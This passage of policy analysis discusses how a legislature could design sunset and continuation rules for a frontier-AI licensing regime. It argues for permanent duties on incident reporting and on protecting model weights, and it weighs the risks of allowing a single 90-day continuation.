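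A legislature could reduce the harm by putting basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents and protecting model weights from theft, in a permanent law. The regulator would then still learn about new dangers if licensing lapsed. Of the June draft's main safety provisions, only whistleblower protection was permanent, and the FRONTIER Act dropped it, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out.

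The 90-day continuation in the licensing example would also help, but party leaders who know they have three extra months may start negotiating later. A government could also describe any lapse it disliked as an accident and ask for a longer continuation next time. Allowing only one continuation, and only after a house has passed a renewal bill, limits this danger. The power would still lapse on time if neither house had voted to keep it.
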